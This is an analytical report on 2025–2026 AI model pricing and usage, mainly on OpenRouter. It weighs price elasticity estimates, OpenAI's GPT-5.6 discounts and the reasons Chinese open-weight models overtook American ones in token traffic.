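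When one product's price rose by 10 percent, another product in the same group gained about 1.2 percent, while one in the other group gained about 0.08 percent. The effect was 15 times as strong within a group, with a margin of error from 10 to 49 times. By this estimate, a customer who found Claude too expensive was much more likely to try Gemini than DeepSeek.

The ratio of 15 is more reliable than the elasticity of −0.78. Lisk had to guess how many tokens OpenRouter's customers could have bought elsewhere, and assumed it was as many as they bought on OpenRouter. If it was half as many, the elasticity becomes −1.10, while the ratio hardly changes. If it was twice as many, the model gives impossible results.

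Both numbers depend on how Lisk grouped models into products. If Anthropic's customers move from an old flagship at $75 per million output tokens to a new one at $25, the average price of "Anthropic flagships" falls even though Anthropic hasn't cut any model's price. Lisk used statistical techniques to reduce this problem and got similar results after dropping the weeks in which a product's list of models changed. But customers can also switch between models in weeks when the list stays the same.

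The choice of groups is also open to question. Lisk sorts models into open and closed, which makes Google's cheap Gemini Flash a closer rival to Claude Opus than to DeepSeek's cheap models. Someone who uses a model to sort emails is more likely to choose between Gemini Flash and DeepSeek. Lisk's main checks varied the size of the market and the sample, but not the groups. On Vercel's marketplace, DeepSeek later took most of the share that Google lost, a shift from closed to open that would be unusual under Lisk's model.

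Other evidence supports Lisk's result for expensive models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and Demirer and colleagues saw little effect on other developers' models. When Google released the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash that month, total use grew along with use of the new model, and no rival lost much traffic. Cheap models seem to have attracted new work, while Claude customers mostly moved existing work to the newer model.

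Anthropic's customers behaved much the same way in August 2026, when price was clearly a reason to switch models. Nine in ten teams that had used Claude Fable 5 on Vercel's marketplace cut back on it, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. More of them moved to Claude Opus 5, which cost about half as much per token, than to any other model, and most of the money stayed with Anthropic.

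### OpenAI's discounts in July and August 2026

Researchers had lacked a large, sudden price cut on popular models to study until OpenAI discounted two versions of GPT-5.6 in July 2026. It had released three versions on July 9: the flagship Sol, the mid-sized Terra and the small Luna. From July 27 to August 14, Terra and Luna were half price on OpenRouter, while Sol stayed at its normal price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares usage in that period with the 19 days before it.

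The discount was more than half for most of the period because OpenAI also cut its list prices on July 30, by 80 percent for Luna and 20 percent for Terra. Luna had cost $1 for input and $6 for output, according to 24 Канал's *OpenAI обвалює ціни*. The new list prices in the table come from The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*, and Terra's launch price is calculated from its 20 percent cut. All prices are for input and output, in dollars per million tokens.

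| | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price at launch | 1.00 / 6.00 | 2.50 / 15.00 | not discounted |
| List price from July 30 | 0.20 / 1.20 | 2.00 / 12.00 | unchanged |
| Price on OpenRouter, July 30 to August 14 | 0.10 / 0.60 | 1.00 / 6.00 | unchanged |
| Total price cut | 90% | 60% | none |
| Daily tokens, times as many as before | 13.8 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| Spending, times as much as before | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
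| Implied elasticity | −1.1 | −1.9 | none |

For Luna, the elasticity is ln(13.8) ÷ ln(0.1), or −1.14. For Terra, it is ln(5.6) ÷ ln(0.4), or −1.88. These results depend heavily on the starting price. Counting only the half-price offer would give −3.8 for Luna and −2.5 for Terra, which would make Luna's customers look more sensitive to price than Terra's.

The figures of −1.1 and −1.9 are calculated as if the full cut applied from the first day. The discount was only 50 percent for the first three days, and adjusting for this gives roughly −1.3 and −2.0. Subtracting the 11 percent growth that Sol had without a discount moves both figures slightly closer to zero. In all of these calculations, customers spent more on Luna and Terra after the cut than before it.

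### Why new models make a poor test

Luna and Terra were 18 days old when the discount began. A new model's traffic often climbs for weeks as developers test it and move work over. The "before" period also includes July 8, the day before the models came out. Part of the growth that the calculation attributes to the discount was therefore probably ordinary growth from a low base.

Sol's flat traffic partly answers this, since Sol came out on the same day as Luna and Terra. But developers can start using a flagship for difficult work at once, while companies usually test a small model before using it in automated jobs, as Lindy did with V4 Flash. So Luna and Terra could have grown faster than Sol in their second month whatever their prices.

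Luna and Terra doubled in price on OpenRouter when the half-price offer ended, yet over the next six days their daily tokens averaged 1.38 times the level during the discount. OpenRouter said most of the increase came from "a few whales", meaning very large customers. If a few customers can outweigh the effect of a doubled price, they may also account for much of the earlier rise.

A temporary discount also encourages people to do next month's work this month. A company with a million old documents to summarise might run the whole job while Luna is discounted. This makes demand look more sensitive to price than it would be if the cut were permanent.

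The older Sol is a slightly better test. It got its own 50 percent discount on August 17, more than five weeks after its release, and usage jumped immediately. The timing is hard to explain by anything other than price. OpenRouter says the jump repeated the pattern of Terra and Luna but gives no figure.

### Where Luna's and Terra's traffic came from

Luna and Terra together went from 0.7 to 7.8 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. OpenAI's other models lost 1.9 points of share and other companies' models lost 5.3, so about three quarters of the gain came from outside OpenAI. That seems to contradict Lisk's finding that customers mostly switch within a group, but OpenRouter didn't publish how much of the 5.3 points came from Google or Anthropic and how much from DeepSeek.

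Other companies' models had about 93 percent of OpenRouter's tokens before the discount and 88 percent during it. Their combined traffic still rose slightly, although Anthropic's fell. They lost share because total traffic grew faster than theirs did. Many of Luna's new tokens probably came from additional work that nobody had been paying another company to do.

Of the more than 100,000 customers who used Luna or Terra during the discount, 32 percent used them again in the six days after it ended, and 18 percent used them at least as much as before. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists Luna's output at $1.20 and Terra's at $12 on September 24, so OpenAI's July price cuts were still in effect. Customers who stayed with Luna paid twice the discounted price but only a fifth of the launch price.

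Six days is also too short to show loyalty. In their longer records, Borri and colleagues found that 41 to 58 percent of new accounts used a large developer's models again within twelve weeks, but only 6 to 13 percent were still active in the twelfth week. A low price may persuade someone to try a model, but users who tried a particular open-weight model were no more likely to stay than those who tried a closed one. In the twelfth week, 4.8 percent were still using the open-weight model, compared with 5.4 percent for the closed one.

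### Using more tokens in all

Total use of AI grew enormously while prices fell, but falling prices did not necessarily cause the growth. Walker reports that OpenRouter's traffic rose from about half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 164 trillion in late September 2026, while the average price paid fell from $0.77 to $0.14 per million tokens. The formula gives an elasticity of −3.4, much larger in magnitude than in any of the studies.

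But the formula attributes the whole change in demand over those 20 months to price, even though OpenRouter also gained customers, models improved, and the use of agents spread. The average price also depends on which models customers choose, so it isn't an independent cause. When customers move from Claude to DeepSeek for any reason, the average price falls, even if neither company has changed its prices.

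A similar calculation has attracted a lot of attention from investors. In 2026 OpenRouter's tokens grew 44-fold and spending on them grew 7.6-fold, according to 聯合新聞網's *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026). OpenRouter's measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 to 1.6 in the third quarter and to 1.2 so far in the fourth. *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) describes it as falling ever closer to zero, but at 1.2, spending still rises when prices fall.

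Data on companies' bills show the same slowdown. Fortune reported in June that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, citing an index from the data company Silicon Data. But Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that spending on tokens at companies that use Ramp grew only 1.5 percent across August and September, although prices fell and the companies used more tokens. Flat spending means that token use grew about as fast as prices fell, an apparent elasticity of one. The same pattern would appear if companies had fixed AI budgets and used whatever tokens the money bought.

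### From Claude or GPT to a Chinese model

Lisk's estimates imply that if all the closed models became ten times as expensive, open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens would rise only from 21 to 31 percent. Of every 100 tokens in Lisk's market, customers bought about 50 outside OpenRouter, 39 from closed models on it and 11 from open ones. The equation multiplies the closed models' weight by 10 to the power of −0.211, or 0.615, which reduces their 39 to 24 and leaves the other two numbers unchanged.

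The discounts suggest a far stronger response. With Terra's elasticity of −1.9, a model that became ten times cheaper would get about 76 times as many tokens. Neither number is a good forecast, because a tenfold change is far outside the range of price changes Lisk could observe, and Terra was a new model with almost no traffic to begin with.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between customers. Someone choosing between Luna and V4 Flash wants a small, cheap model for simple work and has several good alternatives, so they may well respond strongly to price. Price may well have little effect on someone who pays for Claude Opus, because they have already turned down many cheaper models, including Anthropic's own.

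The same division appears across types of work. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025, people who used OpenRouter for translation paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, while those who used it for search engine optimisation paid $1.40. The models used for programming had the highest average benchmark scores and those used for translation the lowest. A cheap Chinese model could therefore take translation work from another cheap model with little effect on how many programmers used Claude.

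It is plausible that low prices helped Chinese models take traffic from Gemini Flash and other cheap American models, and brought in work that nobody would have paid Claude's prices for. There is much less evidence that many developers left Claude or GPT's flagships because of price alone. Lindy did, but the studies suggest it was unusual.

These studies don't show whether such moves became common later in 2026. Lisk's data end on February 22, a week after Chinese models first passed American ones in the weekly rankings, and the data in the other studies of how users chose between models end in 2025. An elasticity also measures the effect of a price change with everything else held constant, and by spring 2026 the Chinese models themselves had changed.

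## Why did the surge come in 2026, when the models had long been cheap?

The most likely reason is that Chinese developers released several models in early 2026 that could work as coding agents, soon after programming had grown to more than half of OpenRouter's traffic. Cheap Chinese models were available throughout 2025 but didn't overtake American ones. Free previews made up more than half of the Chinese total in early April, but paid Chinese models still had more traffic than the leading American ones. GPT-5.5's higher price and the suspension of two Anthropic models came too late to have started the surge.

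### Cheap for a year without taking off

Tunguz (2025) wrote in December that open models cost 10 to 100 times less than closed ones, yet their share had stayed at about 22 to 25 percent, apart from a brief spike to 35 percent. Aubakirova and Midha concluded the same month that open models had settled at roughly 30 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. About ten weeks later, Chinese models passed American ones.

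American companies' use of Chinese models rose just as suddenly. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 4.5 percent of these companies' tokens in the first half of 2025, but more than 30 percent every week from February 8, 2026.

The price gap between closed and open models, measured by what OpenRouter's customers paid per token, was slightly narrower in April 2026 than at the start of 2024, and Anthropic's flagship had become much cheaper. The gap therefore can't explain the sudden surge by itself, though it could have begun to matter more when something else changed.

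| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| During 2025 | Programming grew from 11 percent to over half of OpenRouter's tokens |
| Late January to mid-February 2026 | Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 came out |
| February 9 to 15 | Chinese models first passed American ones in the weekly tally |
| April 2 | Alibaba released Qwen3.6 Plus, free to use |
| April 24 | GPT-5.5 went on sale through the API at twice GPT-5.4's price, and DeepSeek released V4 |
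| June | Anthropic suspended two models, and large companies were capping their use of AI |

### The February releases

Chinese models first took the weekly lead because of three new models. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reports that in the following week, MiniMax M2.5 processed 2.45 trillion tokens, up 197 percent. Kimi K2.5 processed 1.21 trillion, down 20 percent, and GLM-5 processed 780 billion, up 158 percent.

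The three new models handled an estimated 2.6 trillion of the 4.12 trillion tokens that went to Chinese models in the week of February 9 to 15. The other Chinese models handled about 1.5 trillion, about half of the American total of 2.94 trillion. Without the new models, Chinese developers would have led only if most of the three new models' traffic had gone to older Chinese models instead.

The new models weren't the cheapest Chinese ones. Output from DeepSeek's older V3.2 cost $0.42 per million tokens. MiniMax M2.5 cost almost three times as much, and GLM-5 cost six times as much, based on Gülen's figure of $2.55. Developers who cared only about price could have used V3.2, which came fifth in that week's ranking.

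The new models were better at agent work. MiniMax designed M2.5 for agents and said an hour of continuous use cost $1, according to ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка*. M2.5 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, though harder tests usually showed a wider gap between Chinese and American models. SWE-Bench Verified may have been the more relevant test for developers fixing fairly routine bugs.

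Data for a whole year show a similar pattern. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) compares each developer's share of tokens in the spring of 2025 with its share in the four weeks to mid-April 2026. The prices are CodeSOTA's estimates of the average cost of a million tokens in 2026. A share of zero means the developer wasn't among the nine largest.

| Developer | Average price, dollars | Share in spring 2025 | Share in spring 2026 |
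|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.31 | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| MiniMax | 0.42 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Alibaba | 0.77 | 2.2% | 12.7% |
| Google | 1.16 | 37.0% | 13.3% |
| Xiaomi | 1.45 | 0% | 13.0% |
| Z.ai | 1.88 | 0% | 6.0% |
| OpenAI | 5.23 | 11.4% | 9.8% |
| Anthropic | 7.78 | 24.7% | 12.3% |

A developer apparently had to be much cheaper than Anthropic to grow quickly, but price didn't determine which of the cheap developers grew. CodeSOTA concludes that customers were choosing models by price rather than quality, because the developers that gained share were all cheap. But DeepSeek, the cheapest in the table, lost half its share. Google lost more than any other developer, although it charged less on average than Xiaomi and Z.ai, which both gained.

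DeepSeek recovered after it released V4 on April 24. Its share of OpenRouter's tokens reached 19 percent in June, Nikkei Asia reported. This time the new model was also cheaper. V4 Flash's output cost a third less than V3.2's, so DeepSeek's recovery fits both explanations.

GLM-5.2 is a clearer case. Z.ai kept GLM-5.1's list price, so a price cut can't be what attracted customers. Quartz reported that in GLM-5.2's first full week on Vercel's marketplace in June, its daily tokens grew about 27-fold and its number of customers about 80-fold. Any successful launch grows quickly from almost nothing, and some of these customers must have come from GLM-5.1.

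### Why agents made the price matter more

Aubakirova and Midha found that programming grew from about 11 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than 50 percent by November. Total traffic grew about 14-fold over roughly the same period, so programming tokens grew more than 60-fold. The starting figure is uncertain because OpenRouter only began labeling tasks consistently in May 2025. It labels a sample of about 0.25 percent of prompts, from customers who agreed to the labeling in return for a discount.

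Requests also became longer. The average input grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to more than 6,000 in late 2025, and programming requests often exceeded 20,000. According to The Business Times, Li Boxun, chief technology officer of the Chinese computing company Infinigence AI, told Caixin that an average exchange had grown from about 10,000 tokens with early reasoning models to more than 50,000 in 2026.

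Suppose one developer asks a model a short question, with 1,500 tokens of input and 150 of output. Another has an agent work on a bug for 50 steps, starting with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each step, the agent rereads everything so far, writes 1,000 tokens, and gets 1,000 back from a tool, such as a test result.

By the end, the agent's record is 120,000 tokens long, but the agent has read 3.45 million tokens of input, about 3.33 million of them cached. The table uses list prices from May 2026 and ignores any charge for storing the text.

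| | Short question | 50-step agent session |
|---|---|---|
| Cost on Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.1 cents | $3.51 |
| Cost on MiniMax M2.7 | 0.06 cents | $0.30 |
| Saving with MiniMax | 1.1 cents | $3.21 |
| Saving for 50 developers, ten times a day for 21 days | $112 | $33,700 |

Choosing MiniMax over Opus saves about 300 times as many dollars on the agent session as on the question, even though Opus costs only 12 times as much for the session and 18 times as much for the question. Few companies would test and adopt a new model to save $112 a month, but a saving of $33,700 would pay for several weeks of an engineer's time. Cost also rises faster than session length, so doubling this session to 100 steps would raise the Opus bill 2.7-fold, to $9.43.

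The growth of agent work therefore helps explain why an old price gap began to matter, but it doesn't explain the timing on its own. Programming already made up more than half of OpenRouter's tokens in November 2025, when only one of the nine most used models was Chinese. Most spending on programming still went to Anthropic, whose share had been above 60 percent for most of the year. DeepSeek's models were used mostly for roleplay and casual chat.

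By early April 2026, seven of the ten largest programs in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* were coding tools or general-purpose agents, and they accounted for 93 percent of the ten programs' tokens. The list includes only programs that allowed OpenRouter to publish their usage. OpenClaw, a personal agent that became popular early in the year, used almost three times as many tokens through OpenRouter as Anthropic's Claude Code did.

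### How much of the spring traffic was free?

Alibaba released Qwen3.6 Plus on Thursday, April 2, and let developers use it for free. That Saturday it processed more than 1.4 trillion tokens, a single-day record on OpenRouter, according to The Manila Times' *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026). It was the most-used model of the week ending April 5, with 4.6 trillion tokens, although it had been available for only four days that week.

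OpenRouter marked two other Chinese models in its top ten as free in early April: StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash and an earlier preview of Qwen3.6 Plus. Counting that preview raises the free share of the Chinese total for the week to April 5 from 45 percent to about 58 percent. The next table shows the same calculation for two other periods, in trillions of tokens. The first two periods overlap, and the second covers the top ten models instead of nine.

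| Period | Chinese total | Free Chinese models | Free share | Paid Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week to April 5 | 13.0 | 7.5 | 58% | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Seven days to about April 8 | 13.8 | 8.7 | 63% | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Week to May 3 | 7.9 | 3.0 | 38% | 4.9 | 3.3 |

Free models turned a moderate Chinese lead into a very large one, but paid Chinese models were ahead in all three periods. All three were peak weeks for free models, which usually had a much smaller share of the traffic.

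The table misses one kind of free use. Gülen reported that the coding tool Kilo Code offered MiniMax M2.5 free to its users for a week from February 12, and that its rival Cline ran a similar promotion. If the tools paid for this traffic, OpenRouter's list wouldn't show it as free. M2.5 fell from 2.45 trillion tokens a week to about 1.7 trillion in the ranking that CGTN (2026) reported on February 28. If it fell because the promotions ended, they had boosted its traffic considerably. But M2.5 kept more than two thirds of its peak volume and stayed in first place.

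The free Qwen traffic disappeared much faster. Coinlive put the Chinese total for April 13 to 19 at 4.44 trillion tokens, 24 percent less than the week before. The total for the week to April 12 was therefore about 5.8 trillion, down from 13 trillion in the week to April 5. That drop of 7.1 trillion is nearly as large as all the free traffic in the earlier week, so few of the free users seem to have stayed once they had to pay. The paid version wasn't expensive. TokenCalc's *Qwen/Qwen3.6 Plus* lists it on OpenRouter at $0.325 for input and $1.95 for output.

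Most of the free work apparently stopped instead of moving to another model. Between the week ending April 5 and the week ending April 19, the Chinese total fell by 8.5 trillion tokens and OpenRouter's total traffic fell by 6.4 trillion. The American total rose by 1.9 trillion, enough to put American models briefly ahead in the top nine. These are net changes, so they don't show where individual customers went.

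While Qwen was free, it also took little traffic from Claude. Qwen had 6.27 trillion tokens in the ranking from about April 8, and traffic to the two leading Claude models had changed by no more than 2 percent from the previous week. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro lost far more. Digital Applied's *OpenRouter Rankings April 2026* (2026) lists it at 4.65 trillion tokens a week around April 1, and a week later it had 1.76 trillion. Some of Qwen's traffic probably came from this other Chinese model.

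So even when Qwen was free, few Claude users switched to it within a week. They may have needed more time to test it or objected to its terms. OpenRouter's *Qwen3.6 Plus Preview* warns that the free preview collected prompts and answers that could be used to improve the model. A company with confidential code would have had good reason to keep paying for Claude.

Excluding the free models, Chinese traffic in the top nine was no higher in early May than in late February. It then rose to 14 trillion tokens in the week to June 7. NDTV Profit reported that the three most-used models in mid-June were DeepSeek V4 Flash, MiniMax M3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. None of them had been in the top ten in early April. This fits Tunguz's description of an open-model market where the leader changed with each round of releases.

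### GPT-5.5 and billing by the token

OpenAI doubled its flagship's price per token when it replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5. *GPT-5.5 Price Increase* (Summerville, 2026) measured the effect on OpenRouter customers who had mostly used GPT-5.4 and then switched. It compared the three days before the launch with the four days after. Prices are the average customers paid per million tokens, input and output combined.

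| Input length, tokens | Change in typical answer length | GPT-5.4, dollars | GPT-5.5, dollars | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | +7% | 4.89 | 9.37 | 92% |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | +52% | 2.25 | 3.81 | 69% |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | −32% | 1.42 | 2.15 | 51% |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | −19% | 1.02 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 50,000 to 128,000 | −28% | 0.74 | 1.10 | 49% |
| Over 128,000 | −34% | 0.71 | 1.31 | 85% |

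Summerville attributes the smaller increases to shorter answers. Shorter answers can explain only a little of the difference for long inputs. At GPT-5.4's prices, a request with 80,000 tokens of input cost about 6 cents, including 0.3 cents for a typical answer of 188 tokens. Cutting that answer by 28 percent would save about 1 percent of the total. More caching, or shorter answers in a few unusually long cases, could have saved more.

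The cost of a finished job may have risen by less than 49 percent. Summerville measured the cost per million tokens, which doesn't fall if a model finishes a job in fewer steps. In Artificial Analysis' tests, the increase was about 20 percent. The first users to switch may also have tried the new model on unusually hard work.

OpenAI's price increase gave some customers a reason to look for alternatives, but it came more than two months after Chinese models first took the lead. Customers didn't have to pay the higher price immediately, since OpenAI still sold GPT-5.4 at the old one. And in the four weeks before mid-April, OpenAI had just under 10 percent of the tokens that CodeSOTA counted. Even if all its customers had moved to Chinese models, the Chinese share would have grown by much less than it had over the previous year.

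More companies also noticed what they were paying when billing moved from flat subscriptions to charges per token. A subscriber pays nothing extra for another hour of agent work until reaching a usage limit, while a customer billed by the token pays for every step. The Call Center Doctors' Claude bill would have been about 25 times as high at list prices as it was with subscriptions.

NDTV Profit, citing the Financial Times, reported that by June several American AI companies were moving customers to billing by the token. Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta had capped their employees' use of AI or pushed them towards cheaper models. These changes could have brought new customers to cheap Chinese models in the summer. But OpenRouter's existing customers had always paid by the token, so the billing change gave them no new reason to switch.

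### The June suspension

In June the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic temporarily suspended both. Nikkei Asia linked this to a jump in American companies' use of Chinese models. Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the last week of June, more than twice as many as at the end of May and 78 percent more than American models. By July Chinese models processed about 60 percent of American companies' tokens on the platform, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

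The suspension probably mattered more as a warning than because customers lost the two models. Three other Claude models were among OpenRouter's ten most-used in mid-June, so customers who lost Fable or Mythos had closer substitutes than GLM or DeepSeek. But a company that had just seen the government make a model unavailable might well have wanted one whose weights it could keep. Chinese models only partly protected against political risk, since the government could restrict their use too.

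It is hard to say how much of June's growth came from the suspension. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in the same month, DeepSeek had just made V4 Pro's 75 percent discount permanent, and large companies were trying to cut their AI bills. By the end of May, before the suspension, Chinese models had led the weekly tally for five weeks in a row.

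## What happened to traffic when the price gap narrowed?

Between July and November 2026, American companies cut the prices of their small models until some cost about as much per token as DeepSeek's. Traffic on OpenRouter didn't move back to American models. Among the nine most-used models, Chinese ones processed about 5 times as many tokens as American ones in late June and 12 times as many in the last week of November. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna became the platform's most-used model for a time after an 80 percent price cut, but the cheaper American models that followed it probably did less work for the money than DeepSeek's.

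### Price changes from July to November

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced the first big price cut on July 30, three weeks after the models' release. OpenAI credited more efficient software, but the savings it quantified, 20 percent and 15 percent, combine to about 30 percent, so they can't account for the whole 80 percent cut. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* pointed to another cause, pressure from cheap Chinese models.

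The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens. "Peak" is DeepSeek's price during Beijing's busiest hours.

| Date | Model | Input | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.435, peak 0.87 | 0.87, peak 1.74 | Doubled at peak hours |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.20 | 1.20 | Down 80% |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.00 | 12.00 | Down 20% |
| Mid-August | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.66, peak 1.32 | 1.98, peak 3.96 | Up 52% and 128% |
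| Between July 30 and mid-November | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.00 | 20.00 | Down from 5.00 and 30.00 |
| September 10 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.15, peak 0.30 | 0.60, peak 1.20 | New model |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | Half GPT-5.6 Luna's price or less |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 20% below Opus 4.7 |
| By late October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 90% below Haiku 4.5 |
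| October 23 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.00 | 10.00 | Same as GPT-6.1 Sol |
| About November 10 | Muse Ember, from Meta | 0.10 | 0.50 | New model |

DeepSeek's peak hours in July were 9 to 12 and 14 to 18 Beijing time, according to *Зафиксирован слом модели ценообразования на рынке КНР*, from the Russian site iXBT. That was 9 p.m. to midnight and 2 to 6 a.m. in New York, so an American office could work all day at the off-peak price. A London office paid double from 7 to 11 a.m.

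The size of the August price increase is harder to establish because *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) mentions the increase without giving amounts. The figures in the table are based on DeepSeek's later peak price for the August version of V4 Pro, with half that price used for the other hours.

DeepSeek then cut prices by up to 32 percent when it released V4.1 Flash, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美AI价格战加剧 DeepSeek推超低价模型*. V4.1 Flash still cost more than V4 Flash had in May, when output was $0.28, so the cut must have been from a higher August price. The August increase therefore covered DeepSeek's small model too. DeepSeek also announced that it would move V4 Pro customers to V4.1 Flash at the lower price, but reversed the plan before it took effect, according to Yotta Labs (2026).

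Kimi K3.1 Pro is only partly an example of rising Chinese prices. Its output cost two and a half times as much as Kimi K2.6's, but a third less than Kimi K3's $15. Global Times reported in October that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, said its new M3.1 Flash cost 70 percent less to use.

Analysts disagreed about where Chinese prices were heading. Bank of America's analysts thought Chinese companies were giving up the price war and starting to charge different rates for different kinds of work. Bloomberg Intelligence expected the war to go on, because the companies still put market share ahead of profit. DeepSeek's behaviour fit one view in August and the other in September.

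### How much of the gap closed

The agent step from the earlier example, with 50,000 input tokens, shows the change best because it includes cached text. The last column gives the cost of a longer step with 120,000 input tokens, also 90 percent cached. DeepSeek's cached price comes from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026), and the other cached prices for November come from Willison.

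| Model | 50,000-token step, cents | 120,000-token step, cents |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, May | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, May | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| Muse Ember | 0.12 | 0.21 |

In May, a developer paid ten times as much for this step on GPT-5.4 mini as on DeepSeek's small model. By November, GPT-6 Luna cost the same as DeepSeek's model off-peak and half as much at peak, and Muse Ember was cheaper than DeepSeek's model at any hour. Haiku matched them only on short prompts, because Anthropic charges five times as much once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, as prompts in long coding sessions easily do.

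Some hosts charged less than DeepSeek. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex.ai, listed 31 hosts on October 8. One of them, Morph, charged 2.3 cents per million input tokens and 42 cents per million output tokens, which would bring the shorter step down to 0.10 cents. By late November, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of 0.94 cents per million input tokens for the October version of V4.1 Flash, caching included, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. At that price the step cost 0.11 cents, only slightly less than the 0.12 cents or so it would have cost on Luna with the same amount of caching.

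The gap with the American flagships narrowed much less. If Anthropic still charged a tenth of the normal price for cached text, the step cost 5.8 cents on Claude Opus 5.5, or 39 times as much as on V4.1 Flash off-peak. In May, Opus 4.7 had cost 66 times as much as V4 Flash. During Beijing's peak hours, Opus 5.5 cost about 20 times as much as V4.1 Flash. Gemini 4 Carbon, at the price Google charged until the end of November, cost about 16 times as much as V4.1 Flash off-peak.

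The price gap also narrowed modestly in OpenRouter's data on actual payments. In October, Walker reported that open-weight models accounted for about 60 percent of the platform's tokens and 26 percent of its spending. Closed models therefore cost 4.3 times as much per token as open-weight models, down from 5.2 times in April. Over the same months, the open-weight share of tokens grew from 48 to 60 percent.

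### Traffic over the same months

The next table continues the weekly tally of the nine most-used models from June, in trillions of tokens.

| Week ending | All traffic | Chinese models | American models | Chinese total, times the American | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 28 | 46.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 宋 |
| September 13 | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 2.8 | Yicai Global |
| October 11 | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 | 4.6 | Chu |
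| October 25 | 188 | 93.5 | 22.5 | 4.2 | Global Times |
| November 22 | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 5.8 | Yicai Global |
| November 29 | 252 | 165.9 | 13.9 | 11.9 | etnet |

The last row, from etnet's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高*, makes the American decline look worse than it was. The American total for that week counts only two models, GPT-6 Luna with 7.39 trillion tokens and Claude Opus 5.5 with 6.55 trillion. Nvidia's free Nemotron 3 Ultra came tenth with 4.33 trillion, just behind the ninth-place model's 4.37 trillion. Had Nemotron processed 1 percent more, it would have taken ninth place, the American total would have been 18 trillion, and the Chinese lead would have been about 9 times. Still, both Luna and Opus lost traffic that week while the platform as a whole grew by 20 percent.

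Most of the Chinese lead came from one company, DeepSeek. In the week to November 29, two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 113.5 trillion tokens, up from 80.4 trillion the week before, and the newer version alone had 40 percent of OpenRouter's traffic. The other Chinese models in the top nine processed only 1.6 times as many tokens as the American ones.

Open-weight models' share of tokens also rose quickly on Vercel's marketplace, from 13 percent in April to 56 percent in August, TechCentral.ie reported, although they accounted for only 14 percent of the spending. August was the first full month after OpenAI's price cuts.

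### Why another count looks much closer

Dong-A Ilbo reported that Chinese companies accounted for about 48 percent of OpenRouter's usage from October 5 to 11, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together accounted for 40.3 percent. The tally of leading models for the same week showed Chinese models ahead by 4.6 to 1. Both figures come from OpenRouter's data, but Dong-A Ilbo's figure counts requests.

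When traffic is measured in requests, a short request counts as much as a long one. If a developer sends Gemini a hundred emails of 500 tokens each and sends DeepSeek a single agent step of 50,000 tokens, the two models process the same number of tokens, but Gemini gets a hundred times as many requests.

The request count also includes all of a company's models, even little-used ones. In late October, Google had no model in the top ten by tokens but ranked second in requests, with about 20 percent. In the week of October 19, the five Chinese companies OpenRouter named together had 46 percent of requests, while the three big American companies had 44 percent. The three American companies had 40 percent two weeks earlier, so their share rose slightly after the launch of GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, though two weeks is too short to call it a trend.

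American models thus handled many short jobs, and DeepSeek's handled more of the long ones. In OpenRouter's chart for prompts in the 10,000-token class, GPT-6 Luna had 267 million requests that week and the newest V4.1 Flash had 215 million. Luna had about a quarter as many total tokens as V4.1 Flash. Tokens are the better measure of who won the agent work, which makes up most of the volume, while requests better show how many separate jobs developers gave to each country's models.

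### When Luna led the ranking

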